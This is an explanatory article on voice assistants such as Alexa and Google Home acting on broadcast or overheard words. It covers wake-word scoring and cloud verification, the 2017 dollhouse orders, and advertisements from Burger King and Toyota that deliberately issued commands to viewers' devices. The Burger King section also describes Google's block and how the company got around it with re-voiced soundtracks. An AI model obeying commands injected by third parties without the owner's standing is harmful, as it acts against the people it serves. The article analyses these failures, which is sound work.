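# Voice assistants that act on broadcasts and on words not meant as commands

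## How a voice assistant decides that it has been given a command

A voice assistant is software that carries out spoken requests, such as to play a song, set a timer, send a message or place an order. Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri are the best known. Many people use them through a smart speaker, which is a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection that works without pressing a button. Amazon launched its smart speaker, the Echo, in November 2014. By September 2018 around a quarter of American adults had at least one smart speaker, and Alexa is now available on over 600 million devices, according to Parker's *What wake words do*, an essay on the technique that made these speakers hands-free.

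Voice assistants have sometimes acted on words that nobody meant as a command, spoken in a television programme, in an advertisement, or between two people in the same room. They have also given unwanted responses to real requests. Some of these failures are recognition errors, in which the device gets the sounds or the words wrong. Others are literal treatment, in which the device gets every word right but acts when it should not have, because it takes no account of who said the words, to whom, or what that person wanted. Better speech recognition reduces recognition errors but not literal treatment, and if anything it makes a device respond more reliably to an actor on television.

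Amazon's engineers knew early on that a voice assistant could act on words not meant for it. *Preventing false wake word detections with a voice-controlled device* (Barton, Freed and Prasad, 2016), an Amazon patent, gives the example of the question "What time is it?" A device with an open microphone cannot tell whether the person is asking it or somebody else in the room. If it answers anyway, it may surprise the user "even though the device correctly recognized the command".

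A voice assistant usually decides that it has been given a command by listening for a wake word, which is a word or phrase such as "Alexa" or "OK Google", and it should ignore everything that comes without one. Parker traces the term to a patent that a shell company for Amazon filed in 2012. Detecting a particular sound is much easier than working out whether a person is talking to the device, and most of the time it is good enough. It fails when someone says the wake word without meaning to give a command. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, wanted "Amazon" as the wake word. Weeks before the launch, Parker recounts, a group of Amazon engineers warned him that the speakers would wake at every television advertisement for the company and start buying things. They proposed "Alexa" instead, a rarer word that would come up less often by chance, though any advertisement for Alexa would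 still have to include it.

### One command, step by step

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, reverse-engineered the software of a first-generation Echo to see how it decides that it has been given a command. They had bought the device in February 2017, and it ran firmware from October 2019. They gained full control of it and decrypted the traffic between it and Amazon's servers, so their numbers come from a real device rather than from Amazon's own account. The numbers are old, and Amazon may well have changed them since.

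Say that somebody in the kitchen calls out, "Alexa, order more dog food."

The sound first goes to the local wake-word model, a small program on the speaker itself that has to run all day on a weak processor. Schönherr and colleagues found that the model for "Computer", one of the four available wake words, took up less than 2 megabytes, and that spotting the wake word used about half of the processor's time. Because a program of that size cannot transcribe English, it compares the incoming sound with the chosen wake word (and with "Stop", which interrupts a request) and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how certain the match is.

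On this Echo, a score above 0.57 counted as an "accept", and the device woke. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counted as a "near miss", and the device did not light up or send any audio out of the house. While the speaker was playing music or was in a call, the threshold for an accept dropped to 0.43.

Amazon's *Hey Samuel, tell me a joke* tells customers that an Echo sends a request to the cloud only after it detects the wake word or somebody presses the button. Decrypted traffic supports this for the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined, which transmitted microphone sound only while its light was on. Traffic patterns suggested that other makers' speakers behaved the same way, except for a Xiaomi speaker. It seemed to upload sounds that nearly matched the wake word without lighting up, so that the server could override the local model.

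If the "Alexa" from the kitchen scores 0.81, the device wakes. It lights up in the direction of the voice, starts to upload sound, and marks where in the stream the wake word should be. The upload includes about half a second of sound from before the wake word. Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification*, a guide for companies that build Alexa into their own products, requires this earlier sound because it helps to gauge the background noise.

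The next step is cloud verification, in which a larger model on the company's servers checks the same audio for the wake word. Schönherr and colleagues date Amazon's two-stage system to May 2017. Amazon also offered the check to other manufacturers, and the first product on general sale to use it was a thermostat, the ecobee4, according to Amazon's *Cloud-Based Wake Word Verification Improves Alexa Wake Word Accuracy*. If the larger model does not find the wake word, the servers discard the utterance and send the device an instruction called StopCapture, which closes the stream and turns off the light. Amazon's examples of words that might wake a device by mistake are "Alex", "Alexis" and "election". A person who says "election" within range of an Echo may therefore see the light come on for a second or two and then go off, with no reply, after the device has sent Amazon a second or two of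 sound. If the larger model also mistakes the word for the wake word, the device can send ten seconds or more of further audio. Apple, Google and Microsoft run similar checks, and some false wakes (activations when nobody said the wake word) get past both models.

Cloud verification mainly checks whether the audio contains the wake word. Even a perfect word detector would therefore accept an "Alexa" spoken by an actor on television, which is an overheard wake word rather than a false wake. According to Amazon's guide, the cloud check also detects mentions of the wake word in media, such as an "Alexa" in an Amazon commercial. This requires evidence beyond the word itself, such as a match with an acoustic fingerprint, a compact description of a recording that lets a system recognise it when it plays again.

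Once the order for dog food passes the check, the servers work out what kind of request it is. *Implementation of Google Assistant & Amazon Alexa on Raspberry Pi* (2020), a set of instructions for building such an assistant on a hobbyist's computer, describes the sequence for Alexa. Speech recognition converts the utterance to text, language understanding identifies the intent, and the service sends a structured request to code that handles that intent and returns the result. The term "intent" can mislead, because it means a kind of request, such as "buy" or "send a message", that the software assigns to a sentence. No step in this sequence checks whether anyone in the kitchen intends to buy anything.

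In the last step, the servers send back a spoken answer as a sound file and have the device stop sending microphone sound. The speaker plays the file and the light goes off. If the intent was "buy", the assistant may also have placed an order.

In newer designs, the text goes to a large language model, which composes the response. The gate in front of the model matters just as much. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (Kim, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) points out that every false trigger that passes the gate goes through the whole chain of transcription, language model and synthetic speech.

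### Where to set the bar

Why 0.57, and not 0.9 or 0.2? The score is a guess from sound alone, and the scores of real calls overlap with the scores of everything else. Somebody who calls from the next room with a mouth full of toast will score low. A newsreader who says "election" may score fairly high. So any threshold *t* brings two error rates with it:

- the false reject rate, which is the share of real calls that score below *t*;
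- the false accept rate, which is the share of other sounds that score *t* or more.

When *t* rises, the first rate rises or stays the same, and the second falls or stays the same. Lowering *t* has the opposite effect. *Handling the Alignment for Wake Word Detection* (2023) states that changing the threshold to improve one of the two measures will inevitably worsen the other.

Suppose that one evening a household calls its speaker ten times, and the calls score 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.74, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.47. During the same evening, the television and the dinner conversation produce five sounds that somewhat resemble the wake word, with scores of 0.61, 0.50, 0.45, 0.31 and 0.18.

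| Threshold | Missed calls (of 10) | False wakes (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.57 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.43 | 0 | 3 |

No row in the table is simply the right one. A missed call annoys the owner at once, while a false wake may go unnoticed, which gives a manufacturer some reason to choose a row nearer the bottom. But a false wake can also invade the owner's privacy by uploading the dinner conversation.

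Reducing both errors together requires a model that separates the two sets of scores more clearly. Researchers therefore compare models by plotting false rejects against false alarms as the threshold changes, and a lower curve indicates a better model. *Towards Data-efficient Modeling for Wake Word Spotting* (2020) does this for the wake word "Amazon", using more than 300 hours of audio from devices in real use. It omits the absolute false alarm rates as confidential, so readers can tell which model is better but not how often either would activate by mistake in a home.

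A developer can choose a point on the curve by deciding how many false alarms are tolerable and then taking the threshold that misses the fewest calls within that limit. For continuous audio, *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) caps false alarms at 0.5 per hour. The recordings behind that figure are speech with no pauses. The cap would allow twelve false wakes a day in a home where people never stopped talking, but few homes are like that.

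The threshold's drop to 0.43 during music is consistent with this. The speaker's own sound covers the caller's voice, so real calls presumably score lower than usual and the ordinary threshold would miss too many of them. But the lower threshold also means that an "election" with a score of 0.50, which would not wake the device in a quiet room, wakes it when a song is on. Barton and colleagues describe a device that can instead become less responsive. In its "slumber mode", it may respond only to the command to leave that mode, and it can require more certainty for that command than for ordinary ones.

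A second check makes the choice easier. López, Luque and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Wake-up Word Detection by Two-stage Multi-resolution Ensembles*, built a detector with a light first stage that is designed to miss few calls. A stronger stage runs only when the first one fires, to reject false wakes. The always-on stage needs 144,400 operations, while running the stronger model continuously would need 456.6 million, about 3,000 times as many. The Echo and Amazon's servers divide the work in much the same way, and a local threshold as low as 0.57 is more acceptable when a larger model checks the result.

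All this tuning addresses only sounds that resemble the wake word, not the wake word itself when it comes from a broadcast. A clear "Alexa" from a good television can score as high as one spoken by a person in the room, so a threshold strict enough to reject the television would also reject the people who use the device.

### Four questions for each case

The steps above suggest what to ask when a device has done something that nobody wanted.

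1. Did anyone say the wake word?
2. Was the speaker addressing the device?
3. Did the speaker have standing to instruct it?
4. Did the action match what the speaker wanted?

The device made a recognition error if the answer to the first question is no, or if somebody did say the wake word but the system got the sentence after it wrong. If the system got the words right and the answer to any of the other three questions is no, the fault is literal treatment.

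An Echo checks for the wake word twice, once on the device and once in the cloud. It has to use the wake word as a proxy for whether someone is speaking to it, but Kim and colleagues note that the phrase can occur in speech that is not meant for the device. The rest of the sentence may not help, because "Turn that on" and "do it again" can sound exactly the same whether the speaker is addressing a machine or another person. Engineers are working on device-directed speech detection, which uses classifiers to estimate from the voice and the context whether an utterance is meant for the assistant.

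Standing means the authority to give this instruction to this device, either because the house, account or money belongs to the person speaking or because the owner has given permission. Smart speakers check very little of this when they wake. Many can learn to tell household members apart by voice, but Schönherr and colleagues explain that these voice profiles are for personalising results and don't affect who can wake the device. Manufacturers want visitors to be able to use it. The profiles are also not a security feature, since a similar voice or a recording can fool them. The system's closest equivalent to what the person wanted is the intent label, which is based on the wording.

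The second question draws on ideas older than the devices. In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished three kinds of listener: the person being addressed, others in the conversation who are not being addressed at that moment, and people who merely overhear. Clark and Carlson (1982), in *Hearers and speech acts*, similarly distinguished the direct addressee from others who take part. Clark (1996), in *Using language*, adds that overhearers have no rights or responsibilities in the talk and cannot count on the speaker having chosen words they will understand. A request is made to its addressee, so a voice assistant that picks up a request meant for somebody else should not carry it out. Television is a harder case. Messerli reports in an overview of the field that scholars disagree about whether a film's audience takes part in the talk or overhears it. On either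 view, though, a line of dialogue between two characters is not addressed to a machine in the viewer's house. The other idea is that a person can say a sentence without speaking for themselves. Goffman observes that people quote others as readily as they speak in their own name, and Clark separates the person who voices the words from the person whose meaning they carry, as when a spokeswoman reads out a statement by the Secretary of State. Likewise, somebody who repeats "Alexa, order more dog food" while telling an anecdote is not making a request.

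The same invented order can go wrong at each of the four points. In every row below, the Echo responds by ordering something.

| What happens | 1. Wake word | 2. Addressing the device | 3. Standing | 4. Match | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner says the sentence to the Echo and gets the usual bag | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| The owner tells her husband, "Alexis, order more dog food" | No | No | Yes | No | Recognition error |
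| The owner says it to the Echo, which transcribes "frog food" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Recognition error |
| A character in a television drama says it | Yes | No | No | No | Literal treatment |
| The owner quotes it while telling a friend a story | Yes | No | Yes | No | Literal treatment |
| A visiting child says it to the Echo and means it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Literal treatment |
| The owner says it, wanting the usual small bag, and gets a 15-kilo sack | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Literal treatment |

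The "Alexis" case belongs under recognition errors because the system processed the four words after the name only because it had mistaken one name for another. It recognized those four words correctly and arguably then treated them literally.

The visiting child shows why standing, or the right to instruct the device, should be considered separately. The child spoke to the device in plain words and got what they wanted, and the only problem was that they spent someone else's money. An advertiser who writes a commercial to trigger smart speakers in people's homes also addresses the device deliberately without any right to instruct it. Standing also depends on the request. Most hosts would let a guest ask for the weather, but fewer would let a guest make a purchase.

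The 15-kilo sack is the least clear case. "More dog food" does not mention a size, and a human assistant might have got it wrong too. Judging the case requires knowing what the owner wanted and whether a listener could reasonably have worked it out, and a transcript alone doesn't show either.

The transcript may not be enough to check the wake word either, because only a recording can confirm what sound woke the device. Schönherr and colleagues requested the stored data from their own interactions with the companies' assistants. Amazon, Google and Microsoft gave them access to the voice recordings. Apple did not, though it let users delete them. Amazon's history also showed false wakes that the cloud check had caught, labelled "Audio was not intended for Alexa".

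## The 2017 television report and the dollhouse orders

The most widely retold case of a broadcast setting off smart speakers dates from January 2017, when a newsreader in San Diego commented on air about a dollhouse that a child in Dallas had bought. The child's order certainly went through. The broadcast probably did not lead to any completed orders from viewers' Echo speakers, although many accounts say that speakers around the city bought dollhouses.

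### The purchase in Dallas

The Neitzel family of Dallas got an Echo Dot, a small version of the Echo, for Christmas 2016 and put it in the kitchen. They had not read the manual or turned on the child lock, according to WEIS Radio's *Six-Year-Old Mistakenly Orders $162 Worth of Treats While Chatting With Amazon Echo*, which carries an ABC News interview with the mother, Megan Neitzel. On Christmas night she got a notice that an order had shipped, though she had not ordered anything, according to Fox 4's *Girl who order dollhouse with Amazon's Alexa donates it to hospital*. She tried to cancel it, but Amazon replied that it was too late.

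The next day a box arrived that was about as big as her six-year-old daughter, Brooke. It held a KidKraft Sparkle Mansion dollhouse. Guthrie's *Dallas child orders a dollhouse and cookies via Alexa* gives the price as $162.32, while other reports give prices from $150 to $170. Four pounds of cookies came too. The family kept the cookies and gave the dollhouse to a children's hospital.

Brooke's words to the speaker are much less certain than what arrived. Her mother looked them up in the family's Alexa history, where the entry, according to CNN (2017), was "Can you play dollhouse with me and get me a dollhouse?" When her mother recited it for a local station, she said "order" instead of "get". In the same report, NBC DFW's *6-Year-Old Orders Dollhouse, Cookies on Amazon Echo*, Brooke remembered a plainer request, "Alexa can you please order me a dollhouse and some cookies?" Guthrie reports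 that Brooke told another station that the speaker had then asked "Do you want this?" and that she had said yes. But according to Fox News' *6-year-old accidentally orders high-end treats with Amazon's Alexa*, she had at first denied ordering anything and admitted only to asking Alexa about cookies and a dollhouse.

Most later articles repeat CNN's wording, which makes the better story because a little girl asks a machine to play with her and her parents get a bill. Whether that wording can be right depends on how voice purchasing worked at the time.

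### How far a spoken order could get

In July 2016 Amazon told members of Prime, its subscription service, that they could buy tens of millions of products by voice. According to the press release (Amazon, 2016), the customer says "Alexa, order" and the name of a product, then says "Yes" to buy the one the assistant finds. The account needed a Prime membership and 1-Click, a setting that charges a stored card without a checkout page.

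Users could order a product without naming a model. EcommerceBytes explains that the software first searched the account's past orders and, if it found nothing there, could suggest an item from Amazon's Choice, a selection of well-rated and well-priced products. The speaker gave the item's name and price, the phone app showed further details, and the software needed a "Yes" before it placed the order. This is presumably how a request for "a dollhouse" could become an order for a Sparkle Mansion. It also answers the objection of a sceptic who wrote to the fact-checking site Snopes that the story had to be false because Alexa would have asked what kind of house.

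Voice purchasing was on by default. Pullen's *How to Stop the Amazon Echo From Buying Stuff* (2017) explains that owners can turn it off in the app or set a four-digit code that must be spoken to confirm an order. Either change covered all the owner's Alexa devices. Without a code, the only check was a spoken yes, which any voice could supply because Alexa had no way to recognise an authorised user, as Gizmodo's *TV Report on Accidental Amazon Orders Triggers Attempted Amazon Orders* points out. Leininger's *TV station in San Diego fields complaints* quotes Stephen Cobb, a researcher at the security company ESET, making the same point about house guests and children. If an unwanted order went through, Amazon took back physical goods free of charge.

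So an Echo with its factory settings could respond to a sentence from the television by waking, transcribing the words, assigning them the intent "buy", picking a product and announcing the price, without help from anyone in the room. It then needed to hear "yes" before it could place the order. In principle the television might have supplied that too, if somebody on screen said the word just after the question, but none of the reports from San Diego describes this. The confirmation step also mattered in a later British ruling on a cat food order.

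### What probably happened in Dallas

Snopes tried the "play dollhouse" sentence and several variants on two Alexa devices and published the results on 7 February 2017. The full sentence produced a shuffled playlist of songs by the band Bauhaus, and another version produced a sample of an album called "Dollhouse Sounds". No version led Alexa to offer a dollhouse for sale, and only the word "order" seemed to start a purchase. Snopes also noticed that, in a video of the family's log, Alexa's response to the full sentence appeared to be "Sorry, I couldn't find the answer to your question".

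The simplest explanation is that Brooke spoke to the speaker several times, that her invitation to play had no effect, and that she bought the dollhouse with a plainer sentence containing the word "order". This fits what she told reporters, including that she said yes, but it is still an inference. She was six and had changed her story, and Snopes ran its tests some weeks after the purchase, on software that Amazon could have changed in between. Snopes also could not get Alexa to take two different products in one order, so there were presumably two requests and two confirmations, regardless of what Brooke remembered.

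Amazon used this point to argue to Adweek that the story was most probably bunk, because the girl would have had to make four mistakes: two orders and two confirmations. This is a good argument against an accident, but it doesn't rule out a child who wanted a dollhouse and cookies, asked for them, and said yes when the machine offered them. The goods did arrive, and CBS News' *TV news anchor's report accidentally sets off viewers' Amazon's Echo Dots* (2017) has a photograph of Brooke posing with some of them.

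If that is what happened, the answer to three of the four questions is yes. Brooke used the wake word, she was talking to the device, and she got what she asked for. She had no standing to spend her parents' money, although her mother conceded that the family had never made a rule against ordering things. The fault is literal treatment, as it was with the visiting child who ordered dog food. If CNN's sentence placed the order, the last answer is less clear, because Brooke may have wanted someone to play with more than she wanted a delivery, although she would still have asked the device to get her a dollhouse.

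### The broadcast in San Diego

On Wednesday 4 January 2017, CBS 11 in Dallas ran the story with Brooke's explanation, "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse and cookies" (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Alexa Hears TV Report, Orders Dollhouses For Owners*, 2017). The next morning, Jim Patton and Lynda Martin discussed it on CW6, a San Diego station also called XETV. Patton said, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse.'"

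CW6 then published a story about the effect of its own broadcast, and HardOCP News reposted the central passage. According to that passage, viewers all over San Diego started complaining as soon as Patton spoke that their devices "had tried to order doll houses". Most of what other outlets printed about San Diego comes from this passage, so a dozen articles that repeat it provide little more evidence than one.

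The Verge's *Amazon's Alexa started ordering people dollhouses after hearing its name on TV* (2017) includes Patton's own account. He did not know how many people the remark had affected, but he had seen one other email and had heard of more, as well as calls to the news desk. The Verge put the total at "a handful", well below what "all over San Diego" suggests. Patton did not think any of the devices had completed a purchase. Nobody knows how many Echoes were within earshot of CW6 that morning, so a rate can't be calculated.

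It is reasonably well established that people complained, but the complaints survive only in summary, so what their Echo speakers did has to be inferred. None of the reports quotes what an Echo in San Diego said. "Tried to order" might mean that a speaker named a dollhouse, gave a price and asked the owner to confirm, or only that it lit up and said something about dollhouses.

Two days after the broadcast, Hackaday's *Alexa, Order Everyone In San Diego A Doll House* (2017) said it was unclear whether any dollhouses had gone out or whether the devices had merely asked their owners to confirm. As the story spread, other writers were less careful and began to describe attempted orders as purchases. Leininger's article, a CNN wire story, says the devices tried to order dollhouses, but its next paragraph says viewers complained that the devices "were ordering unwanted dollhouses". On 9 January,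 Hackett (2017), in *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy*, attributed to the station the claim that Echoes had "placed orders", then reported Patton's doubt that any had gone through. Tech Times' *Alexa Caused Numerous Amazon Orders For Dollhouses Across San Diego* (2017) says further down the article that the number of completed orders is unclear.

In some versions of the story, the dollhouses were delivered. The Howard Stern Show's *Amazon's Alexa Accidentally Orders a Bunch of Dollhouses* (2017) said that dollhouses "began showing up on their doorsteps", and iTech Post's *Alexa Went On A Dollhouse Shopping Spree* (2017) said that the anchor had cost some viewers $160. Pullen's otherwise sober guide opens with a surge in dollhouse sales on Amazon. No buyer's name, receipt or sales figure is given for either the deliveries or the surge.

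Amazon repeatedly told reporters that a customer must ask Alexa to order a product and then confirm the purchase with a "yes". Quartz amended its article, *Amazon's Alexa heard her name and tried to order up* (2017), in response. The original version said that anyone in San Diego with the volume up could have become the owner of a Sparkle Mansion. The corrected version adds that this would have required an accidental confirmation as well, and gives Amazon's position that the newscast may have woken devices but that no order would have gone through without a second step from the user. According to CBS News, Amazon also said there was no influx of dollhouse orders after the broadcast.

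Only Amazon had the order records needed to check this denial, and it also had an obvious interest in making the story go away. Its press statement describes a procedure and contains no count of orders. The remark about an influx appears only in paraphrase, and it would still be true if a few people had bought dollhouses.

Snopes looked for those people. A month after the broadcast, it had found no viewer who had received a dollhouse and no confirmation of unwanted orders beyond repetitions of the story. It accepted that the broadcast might have activated some devices. The lack of witnesses is some evidence that no dollhouses were delivered, because an unwanted Sparkle Mansion is hard to overlook (the Neitzels needed a dolly to get theirs into the house) and reporters all over the country were writing about the case. An order confirmed by mistake and cancelled a minute later would have been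 much harder to find. No completed order from the broadcast is on record, and there were probably none or very few.

### "Ordered" and "order"

Several outlets misreported Patton's sentence as well as its consequences. The headline of The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* turns his sentence into a command, though the article quotes him correctly. PhoneArena's *Amazon's Alexa hears anchorman report story, puts in orders for dollhouses* and IBTimes UK's *TV news anchor accidentally gets viewers' Amazon Echo devices to order dollhouses* put "order" in the quotation itself. The altered sentence would easily explain an order, because "Alexa, order me a dollhouse" is exactly the form of command that Amazon had told its customers to use. PhoneArena's writer reports almost ordering a dollhouse while reading the article aloud, which is some evidence that the misquotation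 works as a command but little evidence that the sentence Patton said on air does.

Patton was quoting Brooke or, in Clark's terms, only voicing her words. Brooke had been telling an interviewer about something that had already happened, and was not asking for anything. "Alexa" is the subject of her sentence, not a name she is calling out, and "ordered" is in the past tense.

This makes most of the four questions easy to answer. Patton said "Alexa", so any Echo that woke had detected an overheard wake word. Owners who had chosen a different wake word, as Tech Times suggested to its readers, would have had no trouble. Patton was talking to his co-presenter and the audience. He had no authority to order anything on a viewer's account, and he did not want a dollhouse. Amazon later built ways to suppress wake words that come from broadcasts, which address the source of the sound without analyzing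 the sentence.

The sentence is harder to classify. "Ordered me" and "order me" differ by one consonant, and English speakers often barely pronounce a *d* right before an *m*. A command may also have a slight pause after "Alexa", where the headlines put a comma, but many people don't pause there, and a system that required a pause would miss their requests.

Two explanations therefore fit the complaints. The speech recogniser may have missed the *d* in "ordered" and passed on "order me a dollhouse", which would be a recognition error after the wake word. Or it may have transcribed "ordered me a dollhouse" correctly, and the next stage may have assigned the intent "buy" because the text contained a form of "order" and the name of a product. That would count as literal treatment, though the term fits awkwardly because the words literally describe an order already placed.

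The Alexa history of one affected household could have settled the matter, because it would have shown a transcript of what the device heard. Reporters had such a log from Dallas, but none published one from San Diego. Snopes tested several forms of Brooke's request but reports no test of Patton's remark.

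## Advertisements and programmes that set off the devices

Three months after Patton accidentally set off his viewers' Echoes, the hamburger chain Burger King deliberately set off Google Home smart speakers with an advertisement that gave a command to any within earshot. What the actor meant and what the devices picked up were in little doubt, so people argued about who may give commands to a device in someone else's home.

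### Burger King's advertisement, hour by hour

The idea came from David, an advertising agency in Miami. In *How Burger King Created the Longest 15-Second Ad in History*, Conick reports the recollections of Fernando Machado, then the chain's head of global brand management. The agency played him a rough version next to a Google Home, which activated and read out Wikipedia's entry on the Whopper, a Burger King hamburger. One of Google's own commercials had accidentally activated the same devices a few weeks earlier. Machado assumed other agencies had noticed too, so the company hurried to film a proper version.

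In the finished spot, an actor in a Burger King uniform explains that 15 seconds are not enough to describe the ingredients of a Whopper. The camera moves in and he says, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" The company chose this odd phrasing because "What is a Whopper?" made the software define the word "whopper". The device's answer was meant to finish the commercial. Digiday's *Watch out, Burger King's using TV spots to trigger your Google Home* points out that the answer turned a 15-second spot into a 30-second one at no extra cost.

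Burger King released the advertisement to the press and on YouTube at about noon Eastern time on Wednesday 12 April 2017. Kell (2017), in *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*, reported at the same time that Google was not involved in the advertisement and that Android phones and tablets could also respond. Owners soon began posting videos of their devices answering the actor.

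By mid-afternoon the advertisement no longer set off the devices. Machado remembered that Google blocked it within two hours, while the Las Vegas Review-Journal put the block at roughly three hours after the launch. Either way, the advertisement had not yet been on television. The agency's prize entry at Cannes Lions (2017) also places the block before the broadcast debut, some hours after the online release.

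A Google Home that heard the blocked version of Burger King's advertisement lit up but stayed silent, according to International Business Times' *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices* (2017). A person in the room could still ask the same question and get an answer, so Google had not blocked the wake word or the question. Google did not explain its method, but SiliconANGLE's *Google forced to block Burger King after it trolls Home smart speaker* (2017) guessed that it had blocked the actor's voiceprint. TheWrap thought it more likely that Google had blocked the sound clip, as it did with commercials for the Google Home. The light suggests that the device accepted the wake word and cloud verification then rejected the audio, perhaps because it matched an acoustic fingerprint of the advertisement.

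That evening Burger King bypassed the block by airing the ad with new soundtracks. Adland counted at least three versions, including one with a woman's voice and one with a squeaky voice. They ran during Jimmy Kimmel's and Jimmy Fallon's late-night shows, and a company spokeswoman said the next day that they had "100% triggered" the devices. That figure comes only from the company, but Business Insider's *Burger King is defying Google's attempt to stifle its latest ad* reports that the new version still woke a Google Home in a test on Thursday.

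Accounts differ on when the company made these versions. Machado told Conick that the team went back to the studio after the block and sent the new versions to the television stations with hours to spare. The agency claimed in its prize entry that other versions were ready beforehand, and Marketing Dive also reports a slate of backups. If the agency and Marketing Dive are right, Burger King expected Google to object and had already decided to carry on.

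Nobody has published a count of the devices that answered. The prize entry gives the number as "thousands", out of 700,000 targeted, but does not explain the figure. The original plan was to show the advertisement on television just twice that evening, but it drew 15 million views online. Greg Sterling, an analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE, thought the real aim was press coverage, since a company that mainly wanted to reach people at home would have targeted Alexa. The publicity figures are also unreliable. The prize entry gives 9.3 billion impressions and $35 million worth of coverage. Conick gives 10.5 billion and $135 million, and reports 9.3 billion as the total for a different Burger King campaign.

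### What the devices read out

The Google Home answered with the first line of Wikipedia's article on the Whopper. That line had called the Whopper the signature hamburger of Burger King and its Australian franchise. In the week before the launch, according to Spin, a user named Fermachado123 replaced it with a sentence that described a flame-grilled patty of 100 percent beef with "no preservatives or fillers" and listed the toppings. Machado used the same name on social media. Burger King would neither confirm nor deny that he had made the edit.

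Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so while Burger King's advertisement worked, whoever had last edited the entry determined what the device read out at the end of it. Before the launch, a writer for The Verge who was working on an article about the campaign changed the entry as an experiment. Consumerist's *Wikipedia Editors Condemn Burger King For Edits Related To Google Home Stunt* (2017) recounts that a Google Home began reading out the altered text only minutes later. According to Marketing Dive, The Verge apparently made the two most widely quoted insertions, "cyanide" and "medium-sized child". Spin dates both to the day before the launch.

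Strangers took advantage of this on the afternoon of 12 April. According to Spin, one user changed 100% beef to 10% beef, and an editor then restored the old opening line. Others then called the Whopper the chain's "worst" burger, a "cancer-causing" one, and finally a product made of rat meat and toenail clippings. An editor protected the page after about an hour. Machado later laughed about the edits with Conick, because everyone knew the claim about rat meat was false.

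It is less clear what the devices recited that night, but the late-night audience most likely heard an ordinary encyclopedia entry. Spin describes an editor removing Burger King's sentence from the Wikipedia page during the afternoon. Late in the day iNFOnews found a lengthy description there that does not sound like advertising copy, and Burger King told reporters that it had been trying to get its own definition back. Business Insider's report that Wikipedia locked the page with the company's sentence in place is therefore probably wrong. Owners who played the video soon after noon could have heard the company's sentence, since it was still there when the afternoon's edits began. Smallbones (2021), in *OK Google, what is a Fernando Machado burger?*, an item in Wikipedia's community newspaper, may therefore go too far in doubting that any potential customer ever heard it.

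### Who may give the device a command

The devices heard the advertisement correctly. The actor said the wake word and, unlike Patton, was addressing the device, so device-directed speech detection might not have helped. The devices also gave the answer Burger King wanted, at least while the company's own text was on the page. The fault is literal treatment, because the devices acted on the command although no owner had given the actor or the company permission to use them.

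José Cil, the chain's president, described the campaign as a way to "punch through that fourth wall" and "connect directly with our guests", which does not address permission. An owner does not agree to take requests from advertisers by having a device that answers any voice. A better defence would be that Google sold it that way so that visitors could use it, and a visitor may certainly ask what a Whopper is. However, visitors can use the device because the host has let them in, while people who turn on a television have only agreed to watch it. The question did the owner no harm beyond a few seconds of speech about a burger, but a broadcast could give a harmful command in the same way. The Review-Journal notes that makers of voice-operated locks were already under pressure to keep out unauthorised voices.

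Many viewers objected on these grounds. One wrote under the video, "You are HACKING". Greg Hedges of Rain, an agency that specialises in voice technology, told Digiday that the advertisement was like finding an app on your phone that you had not downloaded. In *Watching Burger King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy*, Price (2017), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that the wake phrase exists so that owners can control when the device listens, and that Burger King had turned this protection against them.

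Price also feared that Google now held transcripts of intimate conversations, but this seems exaggerated. A device that wakes for one question would mostly have recorded the advertisement and anyone talking over it.

Adland pointed out that the block also raised a question of control, since Google could decide overnight which sounds a customer's device would ignore. The agency wrote in its prize entry that within days Google Home changed to recognise "up to 6 voices only". Voice profiles of this kind, however, do not limit who can wake a device.

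Wikipedia editors objected separately in an open letter, which eleven of them had signed by 19 April. They wrote that company accounts had put advertising copy into an article, and that paid editors must disclose who pays them. They asked Burger King to apologise, and also asked The Verge to apologise for its experiment. Four years later, Smallbones wrote that Machado still owed them an apology. By then the trade magazine PRWeek had listed the advertisement first among Machado's "misses", although it had won a Grand Prix at Cannes and Machado had called it the most successful campaign in the company's history.

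The law seemed to offer owners little protection. Roberts (2017) concluded in *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home* that nothing appeared to stop another company from doing the same. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said that his group had asked the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, whether always-on devices might break wiretapping or consumer law. The agency had declined to investigate. That request concerned the devices, not the advertisement, and the agency would not comment on the advertisement. Despite the talk of hacking, Price did not name a law that Burger King had broken, and hoped that state and local governments would act.

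### Other broadcasts

Two years before Burger King's campaign, Toyota ran an advertisement in Sweden that intentionally triggered voice assistants, though the Review-Journal thought Burger King's was the first to do so. The table applies the four questions to both campaigns and three other broadcasts, and the fault in all five is literal treatment.

| Broadcast | Wake word | Addressing the audience's devices | Standing | Match |
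|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota radio advertisement, 2015 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google's Super Bowl commercial, February 2017 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Burger King, April 2017 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, until others edited the page |
| *South Park*, September 2017 | Yes | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Amazon's Echo Dot commercial, October 2017 | Yes | No | No | No |

Toyota's advertisement used "Hey Siri" to make iPhones switch on airplane mode, so that drivers would leave them alone. It worked only on phones that were plugged in, according to *A SIRIous Safety Message*, the announcement by the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi. Adweek reported that an Android version also ran. Cult of Mac pointed out that airplane mode also disables Siri, so a driver could not undo the command by voice. Promoting road safety is a better cause than selling hamburgers, but Toyota had no more right than Burger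 King to command people's devices, and it went further by changing a setting on the owner's phone.

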